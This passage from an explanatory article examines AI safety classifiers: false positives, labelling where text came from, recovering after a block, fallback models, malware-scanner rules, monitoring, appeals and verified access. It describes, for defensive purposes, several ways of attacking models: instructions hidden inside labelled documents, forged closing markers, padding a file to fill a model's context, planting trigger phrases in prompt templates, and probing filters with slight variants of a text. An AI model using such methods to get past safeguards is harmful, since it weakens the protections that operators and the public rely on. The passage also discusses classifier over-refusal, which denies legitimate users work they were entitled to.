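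False positives can fall without the classifier becoming more accurate. Anthropic attributes part of the 60% improvement in Fable 5.1's cybersecurity filter to a rule change that now lets the model look for software vulnerabilities. This helps programmers just as much as a more accurate classifier would, but it is weaker evidence that the classifier has improved.

### Marking where text came from

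Labelling is meant to help a classifier distinguish a request for a weapon from a question about a file that mentions one, since the two can contain nearly the same words. An application can put a retrieved page in its own field of the request, or wrap it in markers and tell the model to treat everything between them as material to examine. The label can also record the source, such as a website, an uploaded file or another model.

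ESET's objection, that language models have no dependable boundary between instructions and content, applies to any such label. The label is only more text, so a model may still follow an instruction inside the markers, and an attacker can write a false closing marker. Labels that the software keeps separate from the text are harder to forge, but the model or classifier must still learn what they mean.

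The teacher's case is a more ordinary failure. When someone pastes three pages into a chat box, the application treats them as the user's own words and has no record of which model wrote what. The teacher could explain where the text came from, but an explanation can make a model more likely to refuse, as Campbell and colleagues found with claims of authorization.

Watermarks could in principle supply the missing record. Anthropic signed an EU code of practice in July 2026 and now adds an invisible statistical mark to text from Claude models released after 2 August. A detector can estimate how likely it is that Claude helped write a passage. Anthropic is opening the detector first to regulators, media, researchers and similar organisations, and hasn't announced any plan to feed its results to a safety classifier. The mark would also be weak evidence of where the teacher's worksheet came from,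 because another company's model rewrote it, and such paraphrasing probably removes much of the mark.

Even a perfect label wouldn't by itself justify screening text less strictly. A model can write dangerous text, and attackers already present forbidden requests as material to examine. In Cunningham and colleagues' example, the attacker presents the scattered question as a codebase for the model to analyse. That attack would become easier if a classifier were more lenient with anything labelled as a document.

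A safer use of the label is to have the classifier judge whether the assistant's reply would help somebody cause harm, rather than whether the text contains prohibited content. It would then allow a summary of a malicious file for an analyst, but block instructions for the weapon mentioned in the file's comments. The exchange classifier can already do part of this, but waiting for the reply means letting the model read the suspicious document first. That uses more computing and exposes the model to any commands in the document.

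### Recovering after a block

Software has to check for the refusal code to detect a block and recover from it. According to Anthropic, the category that comes with the code can be empty and the explanation's wording can change, so software shouldn't rely on either.

The code doesn't show which passage caused the block. If one paragraph out of 32 is responsible, the teacher can find it in about five tests by sending half of the remaining text each time in a new chat. This fails if the score builds up over the whole document, because neither half may trigger a block. Each blocked biology test on the API costs money, but three pages cost only about two cents at Fable 5.1's price of $10 per million tokens. The larger risk is that the tests look like an attacker's, since an attacker would also send slightly different versions of a text to find out what gets through.

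Once the teacher has found the passage, removing or rephrasing it should be enough. Small changes can work. Llama 3.1 8B stopped refusing a harmless recipe request when Wu and colleagues replaced two alarming words in it with neutral ones. The simplest remedy is to go back to the original page, if the teacher has kept it.

Sending the same text to the same model again usually produces another refusal, so Anthropic tells developers to retry on a different model. The API can do this automatically, using either a model that Anthropic recommends for the category or up to three that the developer names. The user waits through the failed attempt and then gets an answer from a weaker model. If the fallback model is overloaded, the user still gets the refusal. An agent that calls other agents needs a fallback for each of them, because its own setting doesn't apply to them.

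When a streamed reply is blocked partway through, the fallback model receives the text that the first model had already written and continues from there. The fallback model's classifier may then block the combined text too. Anthropic's documentation covers the case in which every model in the chain declines, but does not give a rate for it. Without streaming, the system discards the partial reply and the fallback model starts afresh, which avoids the problem but repeats the work.

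Researchers have to decide how to score blocked tasks. Inspect, a testing tool from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), gives a classifier's refusal its own code so that testers can tell a blocked task from a failed one. It can also retry the task on a fallback model, but the score then partly reflects the weaker model's work. In its results for Fable 5.1, Anthropic counted blocked tasks as zero on one test of computer use and let an Opus model finish them on most others, so a block lowers the score more on the first test than on those.

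### When a security scanner gets no answer

Fallback isn't enough for a scanner that checks code for malware, because the scanner may let a file through if it receives no warning. ESET recommends that missing output trigger further checks. A scanner should record a file as clean only if a model has processed the whole file and explicitly labelled it clean. If the model refuses, the scanner should send the file to other tools, and then to a person if those tools can't classify it.

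The rule has to cover more than refusals. ESET mentions a malicious package whose main file repeated a compliment tens of thousands of times, apparently to fill the model's memory before it reached the harmful part. Requiring a completed reading would catch this case, which a scanner that escalates only when it sees a refusal code would miss.

Escalating refused files takes time and staff. If a company scans 10,000 files a day and the model refuses 0.1% of them (both figures are invented), ten files a day need another look. That is easy to manage until an attacker uploads a thousand harmless files that each contain a weapons request. Tools that analyse a program's structure or monitor it as it runs can do most of this checking.

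### Monitoring, appeals and verified access

Anthropic advises developers to count refusals and successful fallbacks separately, and to set an alert on the gap between them, which is the number of requests that got no answer. If somebody slipped a triggering phrase into a prompt template, as in Zhang, Xiong and Mao's attack, every request could be refused and then answered by a weaker model, leaving the gap at zero while every user received worse service. A second alert on the number of refusals would catch this.

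At a refusal rate of 0.05%, a service with 10,000 requests a day should see about five blocks. One user who keeps typing in a stopped chat can produce twenty alone, so blocks aren't independent, and a day with twenty is more likely than the less than one-in-a-million chance that independence would imply. Counting affected conversations instead of requests removes most of that noise. A spike across many conversations at once then points to a shared cause, such as a template, a retrieved document or a new version of the classifier.

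Finding mistakes after the fact requires keeping the conversations. When Fable 5 launched, SecurityBrief Asia reported that Anthropic would keep all traffic on its Mythos-class models for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests and partly to reduce false positives. Customers objected to the retention. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic announced a system that keeps the data in the customer's cloud storage and, by default, leaves any human review to the customer's staff. Eligible customers could use the model without retention until that system was ready. This protects privacy, but Anthropic will presumably learn less from false positives that only the customer can read.

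Appeals are less developed. Anthropic tells developers whose requests are refused for extracting the model's reasoning to contact support with the request's identification number if a reworded version still fails. It gives no such instruction for biology or cybersecurity refusals. An appeal would take too long to help a teacher with a lesson the next day, but many appeals together would give the company real examples of harmless text that its classifier wrongly blocks. These examples would come disproportionately from people patient or annoyed enough to appeal, and some appeals would come from attackers.

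Companies pay people to find jailbreaks, but no comparable bounty or severity scale seems to exist for false positives. Testers in Sharma and colleagues' study could earn up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. In June 2026, Anthropic opened another programme for jailbreak reports on Fable 5, promised round-the-clock monitoring of key channels and proposed a four-part scale for jailbreak severity. Some imbalance makes sense because letting dangerous information through is usually worse than wrongly blocking a worksheet, but it gives outsiders little reason to document harmless text that triggers a block.

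Verified access loosens the filter for people whose work keeps triggering it. Anthropic runs one programme for cybersecurity and one for the life sciences, and members get looser filters in their own field while the other safeguards stay on. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page lists Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Mythos 5.1 among the models that security teams can now apply to use with advanced cyber capabilities.

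The earlier formula for correct blocks shows why a looser filter for vetted users is reasonable. In the invented example with 1 harmful conversation in 10,000, about 9% of blocks were correct. If vetting reduced the share of harmful conversations to 1 in a million, only about 0.1% of blocks would be correct, and nearly every block would interrupt a legitimate researcher. But a vetted expert could do more damage than an average user, and anyone who stole a vetted account would also get the looser filter. Vetting also takes staff and time, and it favours people backed by an institution. In September, Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of US organisations.

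### Are looser or more visible filters easier to probe?

Anthropic justifies Fable 5's hidden safeguards by arguing that attackers can probe visible ones. This is also the best objection to most of the defences above. A looser filter makes probing even easier, because more wordings get past it.

The objection is right about a fixed classifier, but a better classifier can refuse less and still be harder to break. Cunningham and colleagues made a fair comparison by setting several classifiers each to refuse 0.1% of a public collection of ordinary chats, then counting how many recorded jailbreaks got through. The probe combined with a small separate classifier stopped substantially more jailbreaks than either did alone, without refusing more of those chats. The recorded attacks can't adapt to the new system, though, so a determined attacker might reduce that advantage.

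Deciding whether to make a safeguard visible is harder, because hiding it also removes most of the remedies for harmless users. Developers can't set an alert for a block that returns no code, and users who see only a poor answer won't know there is anything to appeal. Critics quoted by Fortune argued that a tool should either do what the user asks or say that it won't.

Developers can discourage probing in other ways. Anthropic charges for some blocked requests to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards, and OpenAI adds checks to accounts with many risky-looking requests. Both measures most affect people who try thousands of variants. They will sometimes catch an honest tester, and an attacker can spread attempts across many accounts, though retained logs are supposed to reveal this. For most subjects, these measures still seem better than hiding the block. Secrecy is easiest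 to justify where one successful answer could do enormous harm. Anthropic's filters for biological weapons are the clearest example, yet they have shown users a notice all along.
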